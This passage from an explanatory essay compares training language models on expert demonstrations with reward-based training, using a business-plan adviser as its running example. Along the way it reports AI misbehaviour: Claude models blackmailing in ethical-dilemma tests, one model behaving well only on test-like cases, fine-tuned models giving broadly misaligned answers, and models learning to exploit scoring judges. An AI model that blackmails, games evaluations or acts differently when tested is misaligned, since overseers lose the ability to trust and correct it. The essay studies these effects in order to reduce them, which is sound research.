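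The last row is the most surprising. In that data set the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples look quite unlike the tests, yet they worked as well as a set of near-copies of the tests 28 times as large. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. To produce these examples, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 per cent.

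Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results fit that conclusion, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The additional instructions named particular values, such as transparency and deference to human decisions, so the responses differed in the values they expressed as well as in how much they explained. The rewriting step could also have changed any other feature of the responses. A stricter test would compare responses with the same action and the same stated values, half with reasons and half with an equally long passage about something else. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

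A model wrote all of these demonstrations, while people contributed the principles and designed the process. This weakens the argument that demonstrations must come from experts, at least where a model can already produce the behaviour with good instructions. It also suggests that an expert may sometimes contribute more by spending an hour on the principles behind good advice than on another reply.

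Results from robotics point the same way. *RoboTalk* (2026) trained models on demonstrations to coordinate several robots, with or without a written rationale in the text that the model learned to produce. Rationales barely changed the success rate on tasks in the training data (83 per cent with them, 82 per cent without), but raised it from 45 to 58 per cent on new tasks. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would have missed most of their benefit. Adding more demonstrations of the same tasks also kept improving results on those tasks, but had a less predictable effect on new ones.

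Explanations don't always help as training data. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), model-generated rationales failed as training targets for predicting dementia from patients' histories. Their content was evidently useful, though, because including five examples with such rationales in the prompt did help. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.563 when the prompt only asked it to reason step by step and 0.648 when the prompt included the examples. With the examples, it mentioned signs such as delirium in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent without them.

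Reasons help most when an example without them would fit several rules. Suppose the reply to the meal-kit founder said only "Don't sign the lease on Friday. First-year revenue is £240,000." A model could learn from this to advise against leases, or to advise delay whenever a plan contains a mistake. The adviser's actual reply adds that rent and wages alone come to £310,000 and that nothing is signed yet, which connects the advice to a loss the founder can still avoid. If the grid also contains a sound plan with a lease, where the adviser says the rent is affordable and tells the founder to go ahead, a model is much less likely to learn the wrong rule.

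An expert's stated reason may not be her real one, though, and demonstrations are valuable partly because she knows more than she can say. Asking for reasons in every reply could also teach the model a habit of explaining choices that need no explanation. It seems best to ask her only for the reasons a good adviser would give the client anyway, and to let the rest of the reply show what she can't put into words.

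### What a fixed text leaves to exploit

When a model trains on demonstrations, nothing grades its own responses, so it can't discover a phrase that earns undeserved credit. The mathematics makes this precise. If p is the distribution of responses that experts would write to a prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; -H(p)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

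H(p) measures how much the experts' responses vary, and training can't change it. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution equals the experts', so the best possible policy writes exactly as the experts do. A phrase that no adviser uses can't raise the objective, however highly an LLM judge would rate it, and more training on enough data only brings the model closer to the experts. With an RL objective, only the penalty for moving away from the initial model limits how far training changes the policy.

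This is the strongest part of the case for demonstrations, but it assumes unlimited data and concerns p, which in practice describes what the writers submitted, including rushed work, borrowed drafts and missed errors. The equation also concerns text that experts began, and small mistakes can compound when the model continues its own text. If the set of examples is finite, the model can also improve the objective by memorising them.

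The measure that SFT improves can also diverge from quality, as a reward can. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts responses it has not trained on, did not correlate with the quality of LIMA's replies. They trained the model for 15 passes through the data, then chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its replies to 50 prompts held out from training. Even with a fixed set of demonstrations, someone still had to judge when the model had learned enough from them.

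A developer who trains on demonstrations can still select by score when she chooses her data. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data sets and say that this was one of the most important parts of the work. If a developer trains 16 models on 16 data sets and keeps the one with the highest automatic score, any bias in the score affects her choice just as it would affect a choice among 16 replies. Anthropic's experience shows that a good score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than later models that had not trained on them. The researchers noticed this because they also used an assessment that looked quite different from the training data.

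A developer can also turn demonstrations back into a score. Li and colleagues did this by extracting a reward from an SFT model, defined relative to a baseline so that it shows which tokens the demonstrations made more likely. This makes further use of the experts' work, but a model trained on its own responses against that reward can again learn to produce responses that score well and read badly. The developer therefore needs to test the reward against experts' judgements, as with any other automatic scorer.

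## Where training on demonstrations goes wrong

Demonstrations give a model no score to exploit, but training on them can fail in other ways. The model may make errors that build up as it continues its own text, or copy an adviser's manner without learning her judgement. It may make claims it has no basis for, or behave differently in conversations unrelated to business plans. Sometimes the advisers were wrong. Commissioning more demonstrations helps with only some of these problems and can make others worse.

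### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model predicts each token from text that an expert wrote, but in use it has to continue text that it wrote itself. If it begins a reply to the meal-kit founder with "Revenue of £2.4 million comfortably covers your rent", the demonstrations don't show how to continue from there, because no adviser's reply contains that sentence. The rest of the reply will probably build on the false figure.

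Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be for programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Theirs learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. If each step of a task costs between zero and one, their bound on the total cost is

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is a policy's expected total cost over T steps, π is the trained policy and π* is the expert. ε is the probability that the trained policy departs from the expert at a given step, in situations that the expert reaches. The chance that the policy ever departs is at most Tε over T steps. After departing, it may incur the full cost at each of up to T steps, and multiplying Tε by T gives the T² term.

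The remedy is to collect the expert's decisions in situations that the trained policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations, lets it act, and asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds her answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process, finally keeping whichever policy did best in validation. The bound becomes

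$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where ε now refers to situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can put things right within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows with T instead of T². If the mistake is irreversible, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which could take a great deal of an expert's time.

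For a small numerical case, suppose the model writes a cash-flow table in which every row should give monthly figures. It copies the unit from the row above, except that one time in a thousand it switches between monthly and yearly. If an expert wrote the row above, the model gets an average of 0.1 rows wrong per 100. If the model continues its own table, one slip makes every later row wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence like this:

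$$\frac{T}{2} \;-\; \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}$$

With ε = 0.001, this gives an average of 4.7 wrong rows in a 100-row table and 17.7 in a 200-row table, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If a model still slipped once in a thousand rows but had learned from corrections to return to monthly figures after a wrong row, it would average 0.1 wrong rows in the 100-row table and 0.2 in the 200-row table.

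The square is a worst case, however, and later theory gives conditions under which length adds no penalty. One is that the harm a reply can do has a ceiling that doesn't rise with its length, which is reasonable if readers judge the reply as a whole. Suppose that the total cost lies between zero and one. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)}$$

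where p is the distribution of experts' replies, and the KL divergence, which SFT reduces, compares whole replies. If it is 0.02, the model's expected cost is at most 0.1 above the experts', whether the replies have 50 tokens or 5,000. The other condition is that the divergence stays small as replies get longer. Since it adds up over tokens, this requires a model that can reproduce the experts' choices and enough demonstrations to find it. In experiments with simulated tasks, including Atari games, the loss from imitation did not grow with length.

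The second condition, that some available model matches the expert, is hard to meet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) proved that when no available model matches the expert, any objective in the style of next-token prediction can produce a model worse than the best available one, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. An adviser who relies on years of watching small firms fail may well be an expert whom no available model matches.

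For a 200-token reply to the founder, compounding errors are probably a minor problem. They matter more for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools and reading the results. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a version of DAgger in which teacher and student models share the work within each attempt. On software-engineering tasks, this method did better than SFT and GRPO for students of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which the student starts a task and an expert model finishes it.

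The experts in both cases were models, which can label any number of steps. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticises DAgger for requiring a correction at every step, when many steps can only be judged later, and for assuming the expert is always right. Both criticisms also apply to human advisers, who can't always tell whether a question to the founder was worth asking until the founder answers.

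In business advice, compounding errors typically show up as a reply that begins well and later contradicts its own figures. To test for them, a developer can have the model continue the first half of an adviser's reply, and then the first half of its own reply to the same plan. If advisers find the first continuation much better, the model's own text is causing the errors. Advisers can then write continuations that correct the model's flawed openings, such as "I need to correct that. Revenue is £240,000, which doesn't cover the rent." The SFT objective should include only the adviser's part, or the model will also learn to write the flawed opening.

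### The adviser's manner without her competence

A reply can also sound just like an adviser's and be wrong from its first sentence. Gudibande and colleagues criticised early open chatbots for this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Developers had trained the chatbots on ChatGPT's responses, which made them sound much like ChatGPT but improved their factual accuracy far less.

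A model trained on demonstrations can copy an expert's tone more easily than the checking behind her replies. An adviser who reviews business plans may be direct in nearly every reply, but the flaw she reports differs from plan to plan, and finding it depends on a calculation that her reply may leave out. The model can reduce its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss considerably by learning to write "The revenue figure has an extra zero" in the right place and tone, without learning to check whether the figure is wrong.

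Researchers still dispute whether SFT can teach skills that carry over to new problems. Chu and colleagues compared SFT with RL on an arithmetic card game and on navigation in real-world scenes in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They concluded that SFT tends to memorise its training data and struggles with unfamiliar cases, while RL teaches more general reasoning. RL also beat SFT at translating legal texts in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which lists similar findings from other fields. In one of these, RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT on medical multiple-choice questions of an unfamiliar kind.

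A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so the results don't show that RL against a judge of candour that may be unreliable would generalise better than SFT on an adviser's replies.

Even for checkable tasks, the contrast between SFT and RL depends on how researchers set up the comparison. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that a later study, which found the same pattern in mathematics, trained for relatively few passes through the data. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is separate from whether it acquires new ones that transfer. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as or better than RL with suitable training data.

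In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training data matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve tasks from other areas, such as science and planning. RL with a verifier raised it from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used one correct solution per problem, written either by a larger model or by the model they had trained with RL. Both SFT models matched or came close to the RL model in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

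But RL had used more data, because it generated eight attempts at every problem. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it did only slightly worse than RL on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, the two methods did about equally well. They suggest that attempts with a wrong final answer still contain useful steps. SFT did better than RL with the best mixture, which took 90 per cent of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from the larger one.

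They also had a model label the method used in each solution, which produced 138 different methods, most of them rare. Larger data sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods to answer more questions outside mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but some of the differences in score may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

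These results show that SFT can teach skills that transfer, but they don't show that a developer can do without scores. Most of the best data came from a model that RL had already trained against a verifier. Models also wrote every solution, and no business adviser will write 39,000 replies. The finding about rare methods is more useful to someone with a small budget, because it suggests asking several advisers to approach the same kind of plan in different ways. One might redo the annual total, another work out how many subscribers it would take to cover the rent, and a third compare the forecast with the number of households nearby.

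When the trained model reports a flaw that isn't in the plan, the developer should ask it to work out the plan's total as a separate task. If it gets the total wrong, the money is better spent on training with a verifier or giving the model a calculator than on more demonstrations. If it gets the total right but doesn't use it in its reply, the demonstrations probably allow a shortcut. Adding pairs of plans that differ only in whether the total is right removes the shortcut, because a reply that opens the same way for both plans will be wrong about one of them.

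### Facts the model does not know

Experts' replies also contain facts that the model has never learned, or has learned only weakly. Suppose an adviser tells the founder to register with her council at least 28 days before she starts selling food. Even if the model doesn't know this rule, SFT raises the probability of every word in the sentence. The model may memorise the rule, but it may also learn to state precise deadlines whether or not it knows them.

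Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinated more as the share of unfamiliar facts in their fine-tuning data increased. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and followed how it developed. They asked a model each simple question with many different prompts. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

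In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93 per cent. As it began to memorise facts it did not already know, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8 per cent. The drop therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

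Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for why SFT on new facts can make a model get old facts wrong. SFT might teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might crowd out old ones for lack of space, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They trained the model on invented facts about entities labelled with either name-like words or random strings of characters. When the labels looked like names, the model forgot more real facts as the number of invented ones grew. For example, after learning that a made-up place called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the labels were random strings, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts, which supports the interference explanation.

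But in these experiments a hallucination means a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, so the results don't show whether SFT also makes a model more willing to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Earlier work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that it does, because fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data.

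Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried removing unfamiliar facts before training. They split 3,468 crowd-written responses into claims. For each claim that depended on knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. About 79 per cent of the claims passed, and a rewriting model deleted the others. The researchers then compared models by asking them for biographies of 500 people.

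| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing the claims that the model could not recall gave the most reliable biographies, but the resulting model refused half of the requests and stated only about half as many true facts. Many of the refusals were appropriate, since nearly all were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up. Filtering by the model's confidence in each claim kept almost all the true facts and raised the share of supported claims by nine percentage points.

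Kaplan and colleagues offer a remedy for developers who want to keep the new facts. They freeze a copy of the model once it has learned the answer format, then penalise the model during further training if its token probabilities move away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the drop in accuracy on previously known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. When they trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, factual accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 under standard SFT, and an LLM judge rated the self-distilled model's replies slightly higher.

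Deleting unfamiliar facts could be a poor choice for business advice, because the registration rule may be the most useful part of the reply. A better option is to include the rule in the prompt, for example as an attached page from the council, and have the adviser refer to it. The model then learns to use a source instead of its memory. This only works if the finished product will also supply such pages. If it won't, the adviser can tell the founder to ask the council how far in advance she must register. The model can repeat that advice without knowing the answer.

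### Changes far outside the subject

Demonstrations about one subject can also change how a model behaves in others. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

A case from finance is closer to the meal-kit example. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal state towards honesty as it wrote, using a direction they had measured in the original model. The honesty score rose above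 its original level, but the model still gave misaligned answers at least 20 per cent of the time.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence of the effect across model families and sizes, and even with rank-1 adapters, which are among the smallest changes to a model's parameters that developers use. It also warns against relying too heavily on a single rate of misbehaviour. That rate can change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers or researchers move the threshold, and it doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability. The benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data.

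Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the same examples are consistent with several traits. Someone might write reckless financial advice because he is careless about money or because he doesn't care about the user. More examples of such advice don't help distinguish these traits, since both predict it equally well. Which trait the model adopts may then depend on what it learned before fine-tuning.

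Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven, affecting some test questions much more than others. The model's internal response to a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to find a model that fitted the training data equally well without the broad damage, but they found no strong example. Developers should therefore look for a remedy in the data before adjusting the training schedule.

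Nobody would knowingly commission reckless advice, but in the earlier example with 900 drafts, 54 seriously faulty replies could get past the reviewer. Experiments with deliberately bad data don't show whether that many faults among good replies would have any broad effect. Milder side effects seem more likely. If all the demonstrations are blunt replies to founders, the model may also become blunt with someone who wants help writing a condolence letter. Useful behaviour can spread too. Anthropic's examples of advice about ethical dilemmas changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself.

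The developer needs a fixed set of prompts on unrelated subjects to detect these changes, because tests on business plans will not reveal them. People can then compare replies from before and after training without knowing which is which. Adding a few hundred good replies on other subjects to the training data, such as condolence letters, recipes and homework explanations in a normal tone, should help limit the bluntness to business advice, because these examples are evidence against the broader trait.

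### Experts who are often wrong

A model that imitates experts perfectly will still perform poorly if the experts are often wrong. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied this by deliberately weakening the supervision. They had small models (2 billion or 7 billion parameters) write demonstrations for larger ones (7 billion or 70 billion) and compare pairs of responses. The tasks covered school mathematics, database queries, and instructions that included some unsafe requests.

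After SFT on a small model's demonstrations, the larger model was more accurate than the small model in every setting, presumably because it already had much of the ability and needed the demonstrations mainly to learn the task. But it also learned the small model's mistakes, and it was still much less accurate than the same larger model trained on correct demonstrations.

Many training pipelines next use comparisons between responses to improve the model further. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, DPO improved the model little or not at all beyond supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO did improve the model when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so the unreliable comparisons largely explain the earlier result.

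They attribute the failure to the penalty for moving away from the initial model. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty leads to over-optimisation. A strong penalty prevents that but keeps the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes from SFT. Versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons didn't solve the problem, perhaps because they assume random errors, whereas a weak supervisor repeatedly makes the same kinds of mistake.

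Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose the comparison, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the data in each round.
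5. Train a new model from the beginning on the corrected data, and repeat.

Dividing the data matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in examples it has trained on. Starting again from the original model also prevents the new model from inheriting what earlier ones learned from the faulty examples.

The supervisor doesn't have to be very accurate to improve the demonstrations. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one right answer and one wrong one, and the existing demonstration is the right one in 50 of them. A supervisor who chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time replaces 30 wrong demonstrations with right ones and 20 right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 10. When the researchers replaced demonstrations automatically, without a supervisor, performance got worse on every task.

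The clearest figures come from school mathematics, where a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. They are the larger model's accuracy after each round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also did better than DPO in the other three settings with simulated supervisors. The gains in mathematics were modest, but they can't be due to a judge's preferences because a program checked the answers.

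The researchers repeated the experiment with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute to compare two responses. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an actual forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker replaced this with a model's correct explanation. In each of two rounds, workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence in more than a fifth of cases. Refinement again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. But GPT-4o judged the results, and an LLM judge may favour text that a model wrote.

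Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt acknowledge that they tested only DPO, and that RL with a separate reward model might behave differently. Their workers also lacked time, whereas even experts with plenty of time can't be sure which research plan is best.

For business advice, refinement is most useful for correcting factual mistakes. If several advisers forgot to include tax, a model trained on the others' replies may well include it, and a fresh adviser comparing the two versions will probably notice the omission. Refinement is riskier for tone and candour, because each replacement adds a model's prose to data that the developer commissioned to avoid such prose. A sensible compromise is to have an adviser correct the original when the model's version suggests that something may be wrong.

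### Tracing a bad reply to its cause

When the trained model gives bad advice, the developer should first check the demonstrations for the same fault, because this takes only a search. If the demonstrations are sound, small changes to the prompt can help distinguish between the other possible causes. The table gives typical cases.

| Symptom in the business-plan model | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
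| Replies leave out tax, and so do many of the demonstrations | Unreliable experts | Have other advisers compare and correct the demonstrations, then train again from the original model |
| A reply starts with the right revenue figure and later relies on the wrong one | Compounding error | Have advisers continue the model's flawed openings, and train only on the advisers' part |
| A sound plan gets a calm, direct warning about an extra zero that isn't there | Surface imitation | Add pairs of sound and faulty plans if the model can do the sum; otherwise train with a verifier or supply a calculator |
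| A reply gives a precise deadline or tax threshold that nobody can trace | Knowledge mismatch | Supply the source in the prompt, remove the claim, or use self-distillation during training |
| Advice on business plans is good, but the model has become curt or careless in other conversations | Unintended generalisation | Remove faulty demonstrations, add good replies on other subjects, and train again from the original model |

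## What expert demonstrations cost at scale

Most of the remedies for a bad reply need more paid time from the advisers. Laboratories often buy this time through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit professionals and manage their work. The most detailed public figures are about Mercor, but many come from the company itself, which has reasons to look large, busy and generous.

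### What experts earn

The highest rate in recent reporting is $400 an hour, for civil rights attorneys. Recruiters were advertising that rate in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Most lawyers are likely to earn much less. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article based on Mercor's advertisements and a Fast Company interview, gives a range of $60 to $150 an hour for legal work.

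The table adds rates from the Wall Street Journal report in Mint, Fortune (2026), and Mercor's listings, including a page from January and *Business Domain Expert*. All are advertised rates, so they don't show what anyone earned.

| Profession | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
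| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers in general | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets | up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Management consultants | $100 | Mercor |
| Specialists in administration, marketing, HR or accounting | $60–80 | Mercor |
| Video editors | up to $45 | Mint |
| Bilingual experts | $10 | Fortune |

The adviser who answered the meal-kit founder would probably earn between $60 and $100.

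Mercor's stated average hourly pay varied during 2026. Fortune found $86 on the company's website in January. Later in the year, Dagens PS found $111, and Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fast Company the average was about $125. In November, Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. These figures may not measure the same thing, since an average over contracts can differ from an average over hours worked, so they don't show that pay rose and then fell. A budget based on any one of them could easily be off by a fifth.

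Average pay for "AI trainers" as a whole is much lower. Mercor's compilation of job-site data, which Dagens PS cites, gives a mean of $31 an hour. It lists rates of $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals.

### What laboratories pay

A laboratory pays more than the expert receives, because the recruiting company keeps a share. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60 to 70 per cent of what customers pay Mercor. On that estimate, an hour for which the expert receives $111 costs the laboratory between $159 and $185.

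Mercor's other claims fit this only loosely. In a post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody reported gross sales of $250 million in the latest month. Mercor says on its website that it pays experts more than $4 million a day, or at least $120 million a month. That minimum would be only 48 per cent of sales. Either the payouts are well above $4 million a day or the experts' share is now lower than Sacra thought.

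The best-supported revenue figures come from company documents. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

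Much of this money buys scores rather than demonstrations. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that the market is worth at least $17 billion, and describes Mercor's experts grading responses against rubrics that they wrote after consulting colleagues. One topic listed in the programme notes for Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* is why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. On one project described by 凤凰网, workers wrote a request, an ideal response and a detailed list of what made the response ideal, and each task took hours. A developer that chooses scores therefore still has to pay experts, and two hours of an adviser's time on one prompt cost the same whether the adviser writes a rubric or a demonstration.

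### Whether experts are scarce

According to Dagens PS, Foody told Fast Company that demand from laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He sells this labour, and the claim as reported omits which professions are in short supply and at what price.

Published figures don't suggest that experts are scarce, but they count very different things. Mercor claims more than 5 million experts on its home page, and Mercor (2026) claimed over 4 million "vetted" ones in March. Foody told Fast Company that Mercor's network contained more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. According to Sacra, the network has 300,000 professionals, of whom Mercor has hired 100,000 at some point and a little over 30,000 are active in a given week. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to beSpacific, and Surge AI counts its workers in the hundreds of thousands.

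The payouts give a rough estimate of how much these people work. At $4 million a day and $90 an hour, Mercor buys about 311,000 hours a week, or just over ten hours from each of its 30,000 active contractors. That is equivalent to about 7,800 full-time workers, which is a large workforce but less than 0.2% of 5 million.

Workers' accounts also give reason to doubt a general shortage. The interviews in 凤凰网 apparently come from Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge, which Longreads also describes. One copywriter, called Katya in the article, told him that managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead and everyone in the channel then raced to claim them before they ran out. Nearly all the workers he interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, for harder work.

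Foody's claim and these accounts could both be true. Laboratories may want many more condensed-matter physicists than they can get, while hundreds of copywriters compete for one batch of tasks. The wide range of rates supports this, as does the hiring market for graduates. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16 per cent in a year while applications per job had risen by 26 per cent. It matters to a developer whether the experts she needs for her behaviour are scarce. People who can judge a research plan in a small field certainly are, though competent business advisers probably are not.

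### A worked budget

If an expert takes two hours to write a demonstration, another takes half an hour to review it, and both earn $111 an hour, each demonstration costs $277.50. Experts could instead grade the model's own responses during RL. Grading every response in a run that samples 100,000, at ten minutes each, would take more than six times as many hours as writing and reviewing 1,000 demonstrations. Some methods are designed to need only a tenth as many grades.

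| Work | Expert hours | Experts receive | Developer pays, if experts get 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | 2,500 | $277,500 | $427,000 |
| 100,000 grades | 16,667 | $1,850,000 | $2,846,000 |
| 10,000 grades | 1,667 | $185,000 | $285,000 |

The table leaves out recruitment tests, the drafting of guidelines, rejected work and computing, so a real project would cost more.

On these assumptions, one demonstration costs as much as 15 grades, and the two methods cost the same at 15,000 grades. The hourly rate doesn't affect either figure if the same kind of expert does both jobs, but the other assumptions affect them a good deal.

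| Changed assumption | Demonstrations | 10,000 grades | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $277,500 | $185,000 | Grades |
| Everyone earns $90 an hour | $225,000 | $150,000 | Grades |
| A grade takes two minutes | $277,500 | $37,000 | Grades |
| The reduced grid of 675 demonstrations is enough | $187,300 | $185,000 | About equal |
| Writing takes 40 minutes | $129,500 | $185,000 | Demonstrations |
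| The developer trains three models in succession | $277,500 | $555,000 | Demonstrations |

The last row assumes that the developer can reuse the demonstrations, whereas each new model writes new responses that need new grades. A reward model fitted to the first set of grades might also work for the second model, but the developer would have to check its scores against experts' judgements again. Grading all 100,000 replies is cheaper than the demonstrations only if each grade takes less than a minute and a half, which is barely enough time to read a business plan and not enough to also multiply 400 by 50 by 12.

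The writing costs much less when experts correct drafts instead of writing from scratch. The editors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study took seven minutes per correction. At that speed, 1,000 demonstrations would cost about $68,000, with more than four fifths of that spent on the half-hour reviews. A developer would then be tempted to shorten the reviews, even though corrected drafts need them most.

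These figures don't show which method gives the better model for the money. Nobody has measured how many grades are worth one demonstration of candour, and the number surely depends on what the model can already do.

The price is not much of an obstacle for the largest laboratories. Mercor's customers spent enough in the first half of 2026 to buy more than 1,400 sets of 1,000 demonstrations at $427,000 each. A small company that wants one assistant to give honest advice about business plans may well find a single set too expensive.

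### Working conditions and the experts who stay

Low pay and unpredictable work affect which experts stay on a project. Katya liked one job, which paid well and had tasks that took hours, but it stopped two days after she started, and the client then cancelled it. Someone with a steady practice can't rearrange her week for work like that, so the experts who stay tend to be those with the fewest alternatives. Being available at six o'clock on a Sunday evening has little to do with skill, though some of those who stay are excellent. 凤凰网, for example, describes screenwriters with credits on several series.

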